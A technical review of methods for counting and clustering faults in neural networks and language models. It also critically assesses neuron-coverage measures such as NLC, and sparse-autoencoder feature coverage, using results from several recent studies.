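An image classifier has failed if its answer differs from the photograph's label, provided the label is right. A language model's answers are harder to mark. *ProbeLLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) warns that automated tests can mistake an ambiguous question or a wrong reference answer for a model's failure. *EvalTree* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar problem in Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which model's answer is better. GPT-4 ranked below much weaker models on one group of requests because many of them were toxic and voters tended to prefer models that complied over models that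 declined.

The nearest thing to a crash location is the wrong answer, which is a poor guide to the cause. *Supporting DNN Safety Analysis and Retraining through Heatmap-based Unsupervised Learning* (2020) describes a network that sorts pictures of eyes by gaze direction. Its developers never trained it to recognise an eye looking at the middle, so it labels some of these eyes "top centre" and others "top left". Grouping failures by wrong label would separate these failures even though they share a cause. It would also mix them with failures that have a different cause, because the network also mislabels eyes whose gaze is close to the boundary between two directions.

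A fault also can't be defined by a single fix, because the same fault can have several. *An Empirical Study of Fault Localisation Techniques for Deep Learning* (2024) looked for alternative repairs to faulty deep-learning programs for this reason. If the fault lies in what a network has learned, there is no faulty line of code to repair.

Counting failed checks can overstate the number of distinct faults in a model, just as counting crashes can overstate the number of bugs in a program. *CLASHarness* (2026) tests AI agents on computer tasks, with several checks per task. Twelve of 15 models passed every check or failed at least four on more tasks than expected, and failed one to three on fewer. One early mistake may cause several checks to fail, though a hard task could also do this. For some of the best models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, failures still clustered on easy and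 intermediate tasks after an adjustment for difficulty.

Researchers usually define a fault in a model as the reason for a set of wrong answers, but nobody can observe that reason directly. In practice, they treat two failures as the same if the two are similar by some measure, or if one repair removes both.

### Counting faults by clustering images

Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2021), in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity*, used likeness to estimate how many distinct faults an image network has:

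1. They ran the network on its training and test images and collected those it got wrong.
2. They passed these images through VGG-16, a separate network trained on millions of photographs, which turned each image into 512 numbers describing features such as shapes and colours. They added two more numbers, for the correct class and the class the network had chosen.
3. They shortened these lists with UMAP, a method that keeps similar items close together.
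4. They used HDBSCAN, which looks for dense regions, to form clusters. They discarded images outside every cluster as noise and counted each cluster as one fault.

The researchers tried many clustering settings and chose those that did best on the silhouette score and a similar score for dense clusters. They also inspected colour charts of the features and saw common patterns within most clusters.

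| Images | Network | Accuracy | Wrong test images | Discarded as noise | Clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits (MNIST) | LeNet-5 | 87.85% | 1,215 | 58 | 85 |
| Digits (MNIST) | LeNet-1 | 84.5% | 1,542 | 72 | 137 |
| Clothes (Fashion-MNIST) | LeNet-4 | 88% | 1,157 | 101 | 141 |
| Objects (CIFAR-10) | 12-layer network | 82.93% | 1,707 | 56 | 187 |
| Objects (CIFAR-10) | ResNet20 | 86% | 1,384 | 78 | 177 |
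| House numbers (SVHN) | LeNet-5 | 88% | 3,009 | 213 | 147 |

Some of these networks were unusually weak. *Empirical Insights of Test Selection Metrics under Multiple Testing Objectives* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used a LeNet-5 that was 98.68% accurate on the same digits, so it made about 130 errors instead of 1,215. Many of the 85 clusters may therefore reflect poor training rather than faults that would persist in a well-trained network.

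Aghababaeyan and colleagues accept the loss of the noisy images because they care most about frequent faults. A tester who wants varied failures should keep those images, since a rare fault may appear in only one or two of them. Aghababaeyan and colleagues also treat the number of clusters as the minimum number of faults, which is correct only if no fault is split across several clusters.

### Diverse inputs and distinct faults

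They then asked whether a more diverse set of test images reveals more faults. Their best measure, geometric diversity, uses a table V with one row of VGG-16 features for each image:

`geometric diversity = determinant of (V × V transposed)`

The diversity of a set of images is the squared volume of the shape that their rows span, where each row holds one image's features. For two images with two features each, the diversity is 1 if the rows are (1, 0) and (0, 1). It falls to 0.01 if they are (1, 0) and (0.9, 0.1), and to zero if they are identical.

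To test the geometric diversity measure, researchers started with 100 images from one class and gradually replaced some with images from other classes. Geometric diversity rose at every step. A measure based on standard deviation rose less steadily. A third, based on how well the features compress, barely changed and took about an hour to compute per set, so they dropped it.

For each network, the study drew 60 random sets of test images at each of five sizes, from 100 to 1,000 images. It compared the number of fault clusters in each set with the set's diversity and with seven coverage measures. Six networks and five sizes gave 30 comparisons per measure.

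| Measure | Significant positive correlations with faults, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Geometric diversity | 30 |
| Standard deviation | 10 |
| k-multisection coverage | 5 |
| Top-k neuron coverage | 4 |
| Surprise coverage, density version | 3 |
| Neuron coverage | 2 |
| Boundary coverage | 2 |
| Strong neuron activation coverage | 2 |
| Surprise coverage, distance version | 0 |

The coverage measures produced 18 significant correlations in 210 comparisons, where chance would produce about five. Geometric diversity did much better, and a tester can calculate it without running the network. But its correlations were weak, between 0.25 and 0.39 for the digit and clothing networks and the 12-layer network. A correlation of 0.3 accounts for about 9% of the variation in rank.

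The comparison also favours geometric diversity, because VGG-16 features determine both the diversity score and the clusters. Images that are far apart by these features will tend to fall in different clusters, regardless of why the network failed on them. Aghababaeyan and colleagues checked for a related problem by clustering all the test images, including those classified correctly, for two of the networks. Sets of images that covered more of these clusters did not contain more faults. This is somewhat reassuring, but defining the faults without VGG-16 would be a better test.

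### Checking clusters against planted causes

*Supporting Safety Analysis of Image-processing DNNs through Clustering-based Approaches* (2023) tested similar methods on failures with known causes. The researchers took images that six networks for cars had handled correctly, then blurred or darkened them, drew masks or sunglasses on faces, or made other changes until the networks failed. Nine kinds of change gave 29 combinations of network and cause. A method counted as finding a cause if at least 90% of the images in some cluster came from that cause.

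| Method | Clusters | Causes found, out of 29 | Clusters per cause found |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 and K-means | 19 | 17 | 1.1 |
| VGG-16, UMAP and DBSCAN | 174 | 28 | 6.2 |
| Inception-V3, UMAP and DBSCAN | 161 | 29 | 5.6 |

K-means, which divides the images into a chosen number of compact groups, missed many causes. DBSCAN, a close relative of HDBSCAN, found nearly all of them but split each into about six clusters. If the 2021 clustering split faults to the same degree, the 187 clusters for the 12-layer network would represent about 30 faults. This is only a rough estimate because the images and settings differed.

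Rare causes were harder to find. When a cause accounted for less than 18% of the failures, the method with VGG-16 and DBSCAN found it 85% of the time, compared with 100% for more common causes. No method did well on causes that accounted for less than 5% of the failures.

The researchers also grouped images by heatmaps, which show how much each unit inside the network contributed to its answer. Heatmaps did worse on average for the planted causes, probably because changes such as blur affect the whole image. A blurred face with a shadow on the mouth and another with a shadow on the eyes may produce different heatmaps and so end up in different groups, even though blur caused both failures.

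The methods ranked differently on natural failures from three networks. The researchers inferred the likely causes of these failures from the image simulator's settings. A heatmap method had the highest purity, at 92%, compared with 87% for VGG-16 with DBSCAN, but it found only 91% of the causes, while VGG-16 with DBSCAN found all of them. A method that succeeds on planted causes may therefore not do as well on real ones. *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024) raises the same doubt about planting faults in a network, since nobody knows how to make them as hard to find as real faults.

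### Grouping a language model's wrong answers

Suppose a language model gets three questions wrong:

- Question 1 is about a train. The model adds 50 minutes to 9:40 and answers 9:90.
- Question 2 is about a recipe, and the model makes the same mistake with a cooking time.
- Question 3 is about another train. The model adds correctly but starts from the arrival time instead of the departure time.

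A useful grouping would put questions 1 and 2 together and leave question 3 alone. The result depends on what the tool compares:

| Compared | Likely groups | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | {1, 3}, {2} | Splits the adding mistake and merges part of it with the misreading |
| Skill needed | {1, 2, 3} | Merges both mistakes |
| Written description of the mistake | {1, 2}, {3} | None, if the descriptions are accurate and consistent |
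| Internal activations | {1, 3}, {2}, if the topic dominates | The same as for topic |

EvalTree groups questions by skill, using a language model to describe the skill each question needs and then sorting the descriptions into a tree, from broad skills to narrow ones. On a set of mathematics problems, GPT-4o mini correctly answered 75.1% of questions about combinations and arrangements, but only 49.1% of those about geometry with trigonometry. These scores show where a model is weak, but the wrong answers in one branch may have different causes.

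Huang and colleagues argue that grouping by the question alone mostly sorts failures by topic and merges different kinds of mistake. Their tool, ProbeLLM, has a language model compare each wrong answer with the correct one and describe the error. ProbeLLM then groups failures by both the question and this description. To work out what a group has in common, it compares failures at the edge of the group with similar questions that the tested model answered correctly. For example, if the tested model can add 10 minutes to 9:40, its problem is probably with passing the hour, not with adding times in general.

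Other tools rely mainly on the description. *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas* (2026) uses a language model to identify the first major error in each wrong answer, so that later consequences of that error don't create extra groups. By default it allows at most 25 clusters, so it will merge some kinds of error if there are more than 25. *LLM-as-a-qualitative-judge* (2025) takes failures one at a time and either assigns each to an existing type or creates a new one. The order can matter because a broad type created early may include later failures that should have had their own type.

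Sorting failure descriptions by topic can also group different failures together. *Unsupervised Discovery of Failure Taxonomies from Deployment Logs* (2025) found that a standard tool for this put robots' missing steps, wrong actions and actions in the wrong order into the same general planning groups. Even a good description covers only the visible mistake. Two answers may both contain a wrong date, one because the model never learned the date and the other because it misread the question.

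*FailureScope* (2026) groups tasks mainly by which models fail them and makes almost no use of descriptions. Its 25 clusters overlap heavily (silhouette score 0.119), but shuffling each model's results showed that the pattern was not due to chance. This approach can group unrelated tasks together just because the same weak models fail them.

Few of these groupings have been tested against known causes. To test EvalTree, Zeng and colleagues chose ten weaknesses and generated scores for an imaginary model that did badly on them. EvalTree recovered the weaknesses better than two other methods in most comparisons. But the imaginary model's failures were organized by skill, the pattern EvalTree is designed to find, so the test can't show whether real failures follow that pattern.

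*TRUE* (2026) describes a more direct check, which adds a suspected cause to problems the model solved and removes it from problems the model failed. In the train example, a tester could change the times so that the sum no longer passes the hour. If the model then answers correctly, and fails when sums it had solved are changed to pass the hour, the suspected cause is probably right.

### Retraining as a test of a shared cause

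For a network, the nearest equivalent to testing crashes against a patch is to train it on some failures from a group and see which other failures disappear:

1. The tester sets aside some failures from every group.
2. The tester trains a copy of the network on the rest of one group, with correct answers, together with the original training data.
3. The tester trains another copy in the same way, but replaces the failures with an equal amount of unrelated data.
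4. The tester compares how many of the failures set aside each copy now gets right, and repeats the test with different random choices.

Step 3 is necessary because the original network got every input in the test wrong, so almost any further training will correct some of them by chance.

Here is an invented example with three groups and 40 failures set aside from each:

| Added training data | Repaired in A | Repaired in B | Repaired in C |
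|---|---|---|---|
| 100 failures from A | 28 | 26 | 9 |
| 100 failures from B | 25 | 29 | 8 |
| 100 failures from C | 9 | 8 | 27 |
| 100 unrelated images | 8 | 9 | 8 |

`specific repair = share repaired after training on the group − share repaired after training on unrelated data`

Training on A gives a specific repair of 50 percentage points (70% − 20%) in A, 42.5 in B and only 2.5 in C. Training on B has similar effects, so A and B are probably one fault that the grouping split. C appears to be separate. Without the last row, the nine repairs in C might look like a sign that A and C are related.

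Aghababaeyan and colleagues used a version of this test without the unrelated data. They added 85% of a cluster to the training data, tested the network on the remaining 15%, and repeated this five times for each of the ten largest clusters in two networks. Zhang and colleagues later tried it on three random clusters from each of four datasets.

| Study | Task | Repaired in the same cluster | Repaired in other clusters |
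|---|---|---|---|
| Aghababaeyan and colleagues | Objects, 12-layer network | 67% | 28% |
| Aghababaeyan and colleagues | Objects, ResNet20 | 69% | 30% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Digits | 67% | 21% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Steering a car | 87% | 19% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Android malware | 81% | 32% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Film reviews | 79% | 16% |

Training clearly helped most with failures like those in the added data, but the results are not strong enough to support Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that each cluster represents a unique fault. *CAFD* (2026) still uses the 2021 clustering method to count faults in other networks.

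If a cluster contains two faults, a random 85% of it will usually include examples of both, so training on that sample can repair both, and the merged cluster would score high on the test. To detect merging, a tester would have to split the cluster by a visible difference, train on one part and test on the other.

The average repair rate for other clusters can also hide a failure that was split between two clusters. The 12-layer network had 187 clusters. If training on one of the two repaired 67% of the other and 28% of each remaining cluster, the split would raise the average by only about 0.2 points. A table of results for every pair of clusters would reveal it.

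The repair may also be superficial. Suppose a cluster consists of huskies in snow that the network calls wolves. Training on them may make the network answer "husky" more often, which would correct the errors on the remaining huskies without teaching it to tell the animals apart. The tester should therefore also test the network on wolves in snow that it used to get right and, as a second control, on huskies from other clusters.

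Even a careful retraining experiment is weaker evidence that two failures share a cause than a software patch is, because retraining can change every weight. In *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020), retraining raised a network's accuracy at detecting attacks on communications from 97.7% to 99%, but the network then misclassified 784 test items that it had previously classified correctly. If two groups of failures disappear after retraining, they may have had separate causes that the retraining happened to affect together.

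The opposite error is also possible. If a gaze-detection network has no category for eyes looking at the middle, more training on the existing gaze directions can't fix its failures on those images. The failures share a cause, but developers have to add the category to remove it. *Black-box Safety Analysis and Retraining of DNNs* (2022) therefore advises engineers to look for problems such as a missing category before they retrain.

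Zeng and colleagues came closer to a proper comparison for language models. They trained one copy of a model on problems written to target the weaknesses that EvalTree had found, and another on the same number of general mathematics problems. The targeted problems improved accuracy 2.5 times as much as the general ones. But accuracy was measured over the whole test, so the result doesn't show whether each group of problems fixed only the weakness it targeted.

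### Repairs that leave the model unchanged

Some repairs are closer to a software patch because they don't change the model's weights. *Self-Harness* (2026) revises the software around a language-model agent. To find failures that one revision could fix, it groups those that match exactly on the final cause the checker reports, the agent's part in that cause and the general kind of mistake. A developer can apply the revision, rerun the failures and then remove it, which can't be done as cleanly with retraining. Like stack hashing, exact matching can still split one fault into separate groups, which happens if the tool describes the same mistake in two ways.

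*Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models* (2026) uses small filters that reject bad output while the model is writing it. When Qwen-7B wrote code in MLIR, a language used inside compilers, one filter that blocked three non-existent operations matched 35% of its errors. The best three of 20 filters matched 51.7%. A filter is easy to test and remove, but it acts on the symptom, like a rough fix that makes a program exit before it crashes. Another filter rejects any molecule with three or more of a certain chemical group. It matched 25% of one model's invalid molecules, which may have been invalid for several different reasons.

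## Testing whether neuron coverage leads to failures

The robot example shows that a test set can reach full neuron coverage and still miss a serious mistake. This doesn't make the measure useless, since code coverage misses bugs too and fuzzers rely on it anyway. Researchers have used neuron coverage to support three different claims, and each needs its own experiment:

| Claim | Experiment | Precaution |
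|---|---|---|
| Test sets with higher coverage reveal more errors | Draw many test sets and compare their coverage with the number of distinct faults they reveal | Keep the sets the same size, because extra inputs tend to raise both numbers |
| Test sets with higher coverage are more varied | Build sets that clearly differ in variety and check whether coverage ranks them correctly | Define variety without using coverage |
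| Coverage guidance makes a search find more failures | Run the same search with and without guidance | Use the same seeds, alterations and computing time |

One claim can be true without the others. A network may handle a thousand varied photographs without error. A search may also find many failures because it alters the inputs harshly, even if coverage contributes nothing.

In 2018, Ma and colleagues supported their coverage measures by showing that adding adversarial examples to a test set raised coverage. But almost any new input can raise coverage, so this experiment needs a control group of similarly altered inputs that the network still gets right. Suppose failing images raise coverage from 40% to 46%, and the same number of altered images that the network gets right raise it to 45.8%. Then only 0.2 points of the 6-point increase come from the errors. A coverage-guided search needs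 a similar control, a second run that keeps the same number of new seeds but picks them at random.

*Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) argued early on that the failures credited to high coverage more likely came from searches that aimed directly at failure. DeepXplore, for example, tries both to make networks disagree and to activate new units, so its results alone can't show which aim led to the failures. *DeepHunter* reports that guidance raised coverage of unusually high or low outputs from 0.04% to 3.1% on VGG-16. But a search that tries to raise coverage will usually raise it, so this increase isn't evidence that guidance finds more failures.

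### Early experiments on image networks

Dong, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, trained 25 networks to classify digits or small photographs. They attacked each network in three ways and retrained a copy on the adversarial examples from each attack, making 100 networks including the originals. The experiment took more than 6,100 GPU hours.

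They ran the same standard test images through every network and checked whether the more robust ones had higher coverage. A robust network keeps its answer when someone makes a small change to the input designed to mislead it. The CLEVER score, one of their robustness measures, estimates how large a change has to be to mislead the network. Its rank correlation with neuron coverage was between −0.16 and −0.29. If no two networks tie, −0.29 means that the network with higher coverage was the more robust one in about 36% of pairs.

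Retraining gave no better support for coverage. Networks retrained on adversarial examples that added more coverage were not more robust. For one measure, top-k neuron coverage, more added coverage correlated with lower robustness on small photographs.

These results are evidence against the idea that testing for coverage and then retraining makes a network more robust. They are weaker evidence about whether coverage helps find failures, because Dong and colleagues compared different networks on one test set, rather than different test sets on one network. The correlations also varied with the type of network.

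In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) changed the coverage of test sets directly. They modified two standard attacks by adding a term that rewards activating a layer's units more evenly, which tends to activate previously inactive units. By varying the weight on this term, they generated 2,095 test sets of 100 images each for eight networks, six that classified images and two that steered cars.

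Eight networks, two attacks and four activation thresholds gave 64 comparisons between coverage and the share of attacks that succeeded. Only two showed a strong positive correlation, and 33 were negative. The average success rate fell steadily as the weight on even activation rose:

| Weight on even activation | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| 0 | 65% |
| 1 | 53% |
| 10 | 51% |
| 100 | 48% |
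| 1,000 | 43% |
| 10,000 | 38% |
| 100,000 | 35% |

Part of this fall is unsurprising because the attack had two aims at once. An unrelated second aim might also have lowered the success rate, but the experiment did not test one. Gradient attacks also calculate which pixel changes bring an error closer. A fuzzer that alters images without this information might gain more from coverage. The experiment is therefore a good reason not to add coverage to a gradient attack, but a weaker reason not to use it in a fuzzer.

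Higher coverage also tended to make the images less realistic. When Harel-Canada and colleagues generated images with DeepXplore and a similar tool, DeepTest, many driving scenes turned completely white but were still labelled with their original steering angles. Nobody could work out the right angle from a white image, so the network's answer shouldn't count as a failure. A tester has to check that altered inputs still have a correct answer before comparing how many failures two searches found.

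In another test, they took 300 digit images, 30 of each digit, that a network had recognised correctly, and altered them until coverage was about 40% higher. The network then answered "8" for 45% of the images. Images of an 8 activate more units than images of most other digits, so pushing the network towards that answer is an easy way to raise coverage. The answers became less varied as coverage rose, but this test used only one network. In the main experiment, coverage and the evenness of the answers were negatively correlated in only 21 of 64 comparisons, and most of the other correlations were weakly positive.

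*Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality* (Yan, Tao and colleagues, 2020) compared coverage-guided tools with gradient attacks on eight networks. The coverage-guided tools found failures, but they usually changed the images more, and more visibly, than the gradient attacks did. The gradient attacks found effective adversarial examples that didn't necessarily raise coverage.

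Yan and colleagues also retrained networks on failures found by either the guided tools or gradient attacks. The retraining protected a network against the method that had found the failures, but not against the other method. The two methods may therefore find different failures, which is a reason to run both. Coverage may not explain the difference, though, because the guided tools also used different alterations, such as blurring.

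Two other studies tested coverage more directly. Aghababaeyan and colleagues compared test sets of equal size and found that coverage rarely rose with the number of fault clusters. Pavlitskaya, Yıkmış and Zöllner (2022), in *Is Neuron Coverage Needed to Make Person Detection More Robust?*, searched for failures in a network that detects people in crowds. They counted an altered image as a failure if the network did much worse on it than on the original. In some runs, the altered image also had to produce higher coverage than the original.

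The search found several thousand failures, and retraining on them improved the network's accuracy by 26% to 64% on average, depending on the kind of test. Pavlitskaya and colleagues found no evidence that the coverage condition helped. Their study comes close to comparing search with and without guidance, but they judged the failures by their value for retraining and did not examine how varied they were.

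### Whether a better measure would help

Defenders of coverage can reply that many of these experiments used crude measures. Sekhon and Fleming argued that a good measure should be hard to satisfy with random inputs, and proposed one that accounts for combinations of units. On three networks that recognize digits, ten random inputs covered 30.5% of the units on average but only 8.9% of what the new measure counts. With 550 inputs from a guided search, coverage rose to 98.5% of the units and 31% on the new measure.

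A measure that takes many inputs to reach its maximum gives a search more to aim for, but that alone doesn't make it a good guide to failures. For example, the number of different photographs in a test set has no maximum, but trying to increase it would not lead a search to failures.

NLC, a more ambitious measure, is based on how widely units' outputs spread and vary together. Yuan and colleagues set out eight requirements for a good measure, such as using exact outputs instead of thresholds and needing no settings, and found that only NLC met them all. In *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) argue that NLC lacks two more basic properties, because adding a test can lower coverage and the order of the tests can change it. Jinhan Kim and coauthor Shin Yoo had helped develop surprise coverage, a rival measure, but anyone can check these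 objections with simple arithmetic.

For a layer with one unit, NLC is the variance of the unit's outputs. Suppose two tests produce outputs of 10 and −10. Their mean is 0, so the variance is (100 + 100) / 2, or 100. Adding tests with outputs of 5 and −5 lowers it to (100 + 100 + 25 + 25) / 4, or 62.5, even though the larger set contains every test in the smaller one.

Yuan and colleagues had noticed that the score could fall and proposed ignoring any test that lowers it. The result then depends on which tests come first:

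| Order of outputs | Score after each test | Tests kept | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, −10, 5, −5 | 0, 100, 100, 100 | 10 and −10 | 100 |
| 5, −5, 10, −10 | 0, 25, 38.9, 62.5 | All four | 62.5 |

In the first row, a fuzzer that keeps whatever raises this score has kept outputs of 10 and −10, and a new output raises the variance only if it is above about 12.2 or below about −12.2. It would therefore discard every input with an output between these limits, including any that could lead to a failure, and collect inputs with more and more extreme outputs.

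In the second row, an exact copy of the input that produced 10 would raise the score from 62.5 to 66, so the fuzzer would keep the copy as if it were new. The scores are also misleading for comparing runs, because the run with two seeds scores higher than the run that kept those two and two more.

AFL avoids these problems because an edge stays covered once a run has taken it. Input order can affect which inputs AFL keeps, but a given set of inputs always covers the same edges, and repeating an input adds no new ones. Measures that divide each unit's range into sections work the same way. They are reliable in this way because they discard the exact outputs that Yuan and colleagues wanted to use.

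Test order had a modest but noticeable effect on NLC in real networks. Kim and colleagues shuffled standard test sets 20 times and calculated NLC each time, ignoring tests that lowered it. The gap between the highest and lowest scores was 0.8% to 4.2% on small photographs and 7.5% to 10.4% on ImageNet. They also found that the last layer contributed more than 89% of the total, so a fuzzer guided by NLC would mostly respond to that layer. They suggest reporting each layer separately.

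They didn't object to the design of a separate experiment in which Yuan and colleagues used NLC to guide a search, so their criticism doesn't rule out that NLC helps in practice, despite its flaws.

The 2026 review also warns against assuming, as Yuan and colleagues did, that altered images make weak tests if the network still classifies them correctly. Kim and colleagues made 101 faulty versions of a network by planting mistakes like those developers make. Ordinary test images exposed 44 of them, and altered images that the original network had classified correctly exposed 46. These harmless images can still serve as a control for errors in the original network, but they may be useful tests for its next version.

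### Results on language models

Most of this evidence comes from image networks, but Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Antidote or Placebo?*, tested seven measures on transformers, the type of network behind current language models. They report five models and four tasks in the introduction but list six of each in the description of the setup. The models include BERT, GPT-2 and LLaMA, and the tasks include sorting news stories, judging the sentiment of film reviews and translating. The models date from 2018 to 2023 and have between 12 million and seven billion parameters, so they are old and small compared with today's leading models.

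To test whether coverage responds to errors, Ren and colleagues started with 5,000 texts that a model had classified correctly. They then added either altered texts that the model got wrong or the same number of altered texts that it still got right. The two kinds of altered text could be very similar. For example, the model still classified a question about medicine correctly when "How" was misspelled as "Htow", but not when "medicine" was misspelled as "medicwne".

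The table gives the changes in percentage points for GPT-2 and LLaMA, which generate text one word or part of a word at a time. Causality-aware coverage, a newer measure, estimates how many connections between units the tests show to be causal.

| Measure | Harmless texts added | Failing texts added |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage, threshold 0.75 | +1.9 | +4.1 |
| k-multisection coverage, k = 100 | +3.8 | +4.2 |
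| Boundary coverage | +21.6 | +22.1 |
| NLC | −1.9 | −1.3 |
| Causality-aware coverage | +0.1 | +0.6 |

Adding the failing texts raised boundary coverage by about 22 points, which is less impressive when compared with the effect of adding the harmless ones. Across all models and measures, the harmless texts raised coverage by an average of 4.6 points and the failing ones by 4.8. The paper's abstract gives the difference as 0.32%, while the figures in its results table give about 0.23 points. By either figure, nearly all of the increase came from adding new texts, whether or not they caused failures.

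The difference was statistically significant in 16 of 33 comparisons, so some measures respond slightly to errors. Causality-aware coverage responded to them in all three types of transformer. This partly supports the argument for better measures, although failing texts raised it by at most half a point more than harmless ones. Plain NLC fell every time Ren and colleagues added failing texts to the original set, as the variance example suggests it might.

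Coverage was much better at ranking test sets by variety. Ren and colleagues compared three sets of texts. The first contained different texts, the second was the same size but made by repeatedly altering a few texts, and the third contained even more of these near-copies. A good measure should score the different texts highest, then the larger set of near-copies, then the smaller one.

The scores followed this order in 26 of 33 cases on classification tasks, and in 18 of 22 on translation and summarising. Random scores would produce it one time in six. The larger set of near-copies usually scored lower than the varied set despite having more texts, so the scores didn't just reflect the number of inputs. Boundary coverage and causality-aware coverage ranked the sets correctly every time, while the two versions of NLC often failed.

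A set of near-copies of a few inputs may not always be low in variety. Kim and colleagues found that 100 randomly chosen images with added noise could produce much the same spread of activations as the full test set, while 100 images from a single cluster could not.

Ren and colleagues also compared 2,500 texts from one category, 5,000 from the same category, and 5,000 split evenly between two categories. Coverage correctly increased in that order in 30 of 33 cases. With a threshold of 0.75, for example, neuron coverage of BERT rose from 59% to 67.5% when the number of texts doubled, and to 83% when half of them were replaced with texts from another category. These experiments measured how varied the inputs were, but not how varied the failures were.

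### Whether guidance made the search more productive

Ren and colleagues generated 10,000 altered texts from 1,000 originals by swapping in synonyms, changing tenses or repeating words. They compared random alteration with a loop that returned a text to the queue if it raised coverage without causing a failure.

| Search | Failures in 10,000 texts | Gain over random |
|---|---|---|
| Random alteration | 1,589 | |
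| Guided by neuron coverage | 1,604 | 15 |
| Guided by strong neuron activation coverage | 1,801 | 212 |
| Guided by boundary coverage | 1,815 | 226 |
| Guided by all three | 2,045 | 456 |

Guiding the search with all three measures raised the failure rate by 4.56 percentage points, which amounts to about 29% more failures. Guiding it with neuron coverage alone found only 15 more failures, a difference that chance could easily explain.

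The larger gains may not come from coverage either. The random search altered only the original texts, while the guided search also altered texts it had already changed. Those altered texts were further from the originals, so another change might have been more likely to cause an error, or to alter the meaning so much that the original answer was no longer correct.

The pattern in the table fits this explanation. Neuron coverage was already close to 100% at low thresholds on some models, so the search that used it may have returned few texts to the queue. The other two measures had more room to rise, and the search that used all three returned a text if any of them rose. The searches that probably reused the most texts found the most failures. The paper doesn't report how many texts each search reused, so we can't separate the effect of coverage from the effect of repeated alteration. A comparison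 with a random search that reused the same number of texts would have separated them.

Guidance also takes time. The guided runs took from 97 to 265 seconds on classification, and from 36 minutes to more than two hours on translation and summarising. Ren and colleagues give no times for the random search, which might have found as many failures if it had run for as long. They also counted every failing text separately, so the extra 456 failures could all have come from mistakes the random search had already found. Similarly, AFLFast had a large lead in unique crashes on cxxfilt but a much smaller lead in bugs.

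### Using neuron coverage in practice

The best current use of neuron coverage is to compare the variety of test sets of the same size. Suppose a tester has 50,000 unlabelled texts and can pay people to label 500. Coverage can help the tester choose between possible selections or notice that one is mostly near-copies. Boundary coverage, or k-multisection coverage with many sections, is better for this than NLC or neuron coverage with a low threshold. If the texts already have labels, it is simpler to count how many come from each category. For images, the tester can also compare selections by geometric diversity.

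Neuron coverage isn't a sound basis for deciding when to stop testing or for claiming that a network is safe. Two images can be enough to produce a high score, and a rising score may only mean that the inputs are new.

Using neuron coverage to guide a search is still experimental, so the tester should also run a baseline. The best baseline is the same fuzzer with the coverage check replaced by a random choice. If the guided run returns 2% of its non-failing inputs to the queue, the baseline should return a random 2% of its own. Both need the same seeds, alterations, oracle and computing time, and each should be run several times. If the network's gradients are available, a gradient attack without a coverage term is a useful second baseline.

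The tester should then remove inputs that no longer have a clear correct answer, pool the failures from all the runs and group them all by the same method. Coverage is worth using if the guided runs reach more of these groups than the baselines do, even if they produce fewer failures in total.

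## Measuring coverage by the concepts that inputs activate

A language model's raw unit outputs are hard to interpret because one unit may respond to several unrelated things and one idea may involve many units. So a tester who learns that no input has pushed unit 1,304 above its threshold doesn't know what input to write next. Sparse autoencoders turn the outputs into a longer list of features, many of which people can name.

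### From activations to features

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train on the activations of the first. Its encoder turns the activations of one layer into a much longer list of numbers, the features, and its decoder tries to rebuild the activations from that list. Training reduces two things at once:

`loss = |activations − rebuilt activations|² + λ × (sum of the features)`

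Features can't be negative, so the second term pushes most of them to zero, and λ sets how strongly. Some versions instead keep only the k largest features. To label a feature, researchers usually show a language model the texts that most activate that feature and ask what the texts have in common.

The robot's network is small enough to do this by hand. Its two units output the left and right readings, L and R, and three features are enough to rebuild them:

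| Feature | Value | Contribution to (L, R) |
|---|---|---|
| Something is near | (L + R) / 2 | value × (1, 1) |
| Nearer on the left | L − R, or 0 if negative | value × (0.5, −0.5) |
| Nearer on the right | R − L, or 0 if negative | value × (−0.5, 0.5) |

For the readings (5, 1), the features are 3, 4 and 0, and 3 × (1, 1) + 4 × (0.5, −0.5) equals (5, 1). After the five equal pairs from (1, 1) to (9, 9), a fuzzer using k-multisection coverage would discard (5, 1), the input that reveals the network's mistake. A fuzzer that looked for new features would keep it, because the equal pairs activate only the first feature and (5, 1) also activates the second.

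Features resemble code edges more than raw outputs do. A run either takes an edge or doesn't, and most features are exactly zero on most inputs, so it is fairly clear which features the tests have activated. A feature's label also suggests what test to write next, much as an edge's place in the source code does. However, a compiler gets the edges directly from the program, while features come from one network's approximation of another.

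Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Less is Enough*, define coverage using only the features that matter for a task. They start from a large collection of reference texts, and a language model judges which features are relevant:

`feature coverage = relevant features active in the dataset / relevant features active in the reference texts`

A feature counts as active if its value on any word or part of a word exceeds a threshold. Suppose a tester is checking a pharmacy's chatbot, and customers' past questions activate five relevant features:

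| Feature | Highest value in the tests | Covered at a threshold of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Doses | 4.2 | Yes |
| Allergies | 3.8 | Yes |
| Children | 2.5 | Yes |
| Pregnancy | 0.6 | No |
| Alcohol | 0 | No |

Coverage is 3/5, or 60%, and the tester should next write questions about pregnancy and alcohol. Coverage would be 80% with a threshold of 0.5, so the result depends on a threshold that the tester has to choose. Questions about football scores would not raise coverage.

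### Finding what benchmarks leave out

Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks*, used features to examine the benchmarks themselves. They applied existing autoencoders and similar tools to five open models with two to eight billion parameters, including Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3-4B. The main set of ten benchmarks covered facts, mathematics, reasoning, ethics and bias. Running an autoencoder typically adds a few percent to the computation an 8-billion-parameter model requires.

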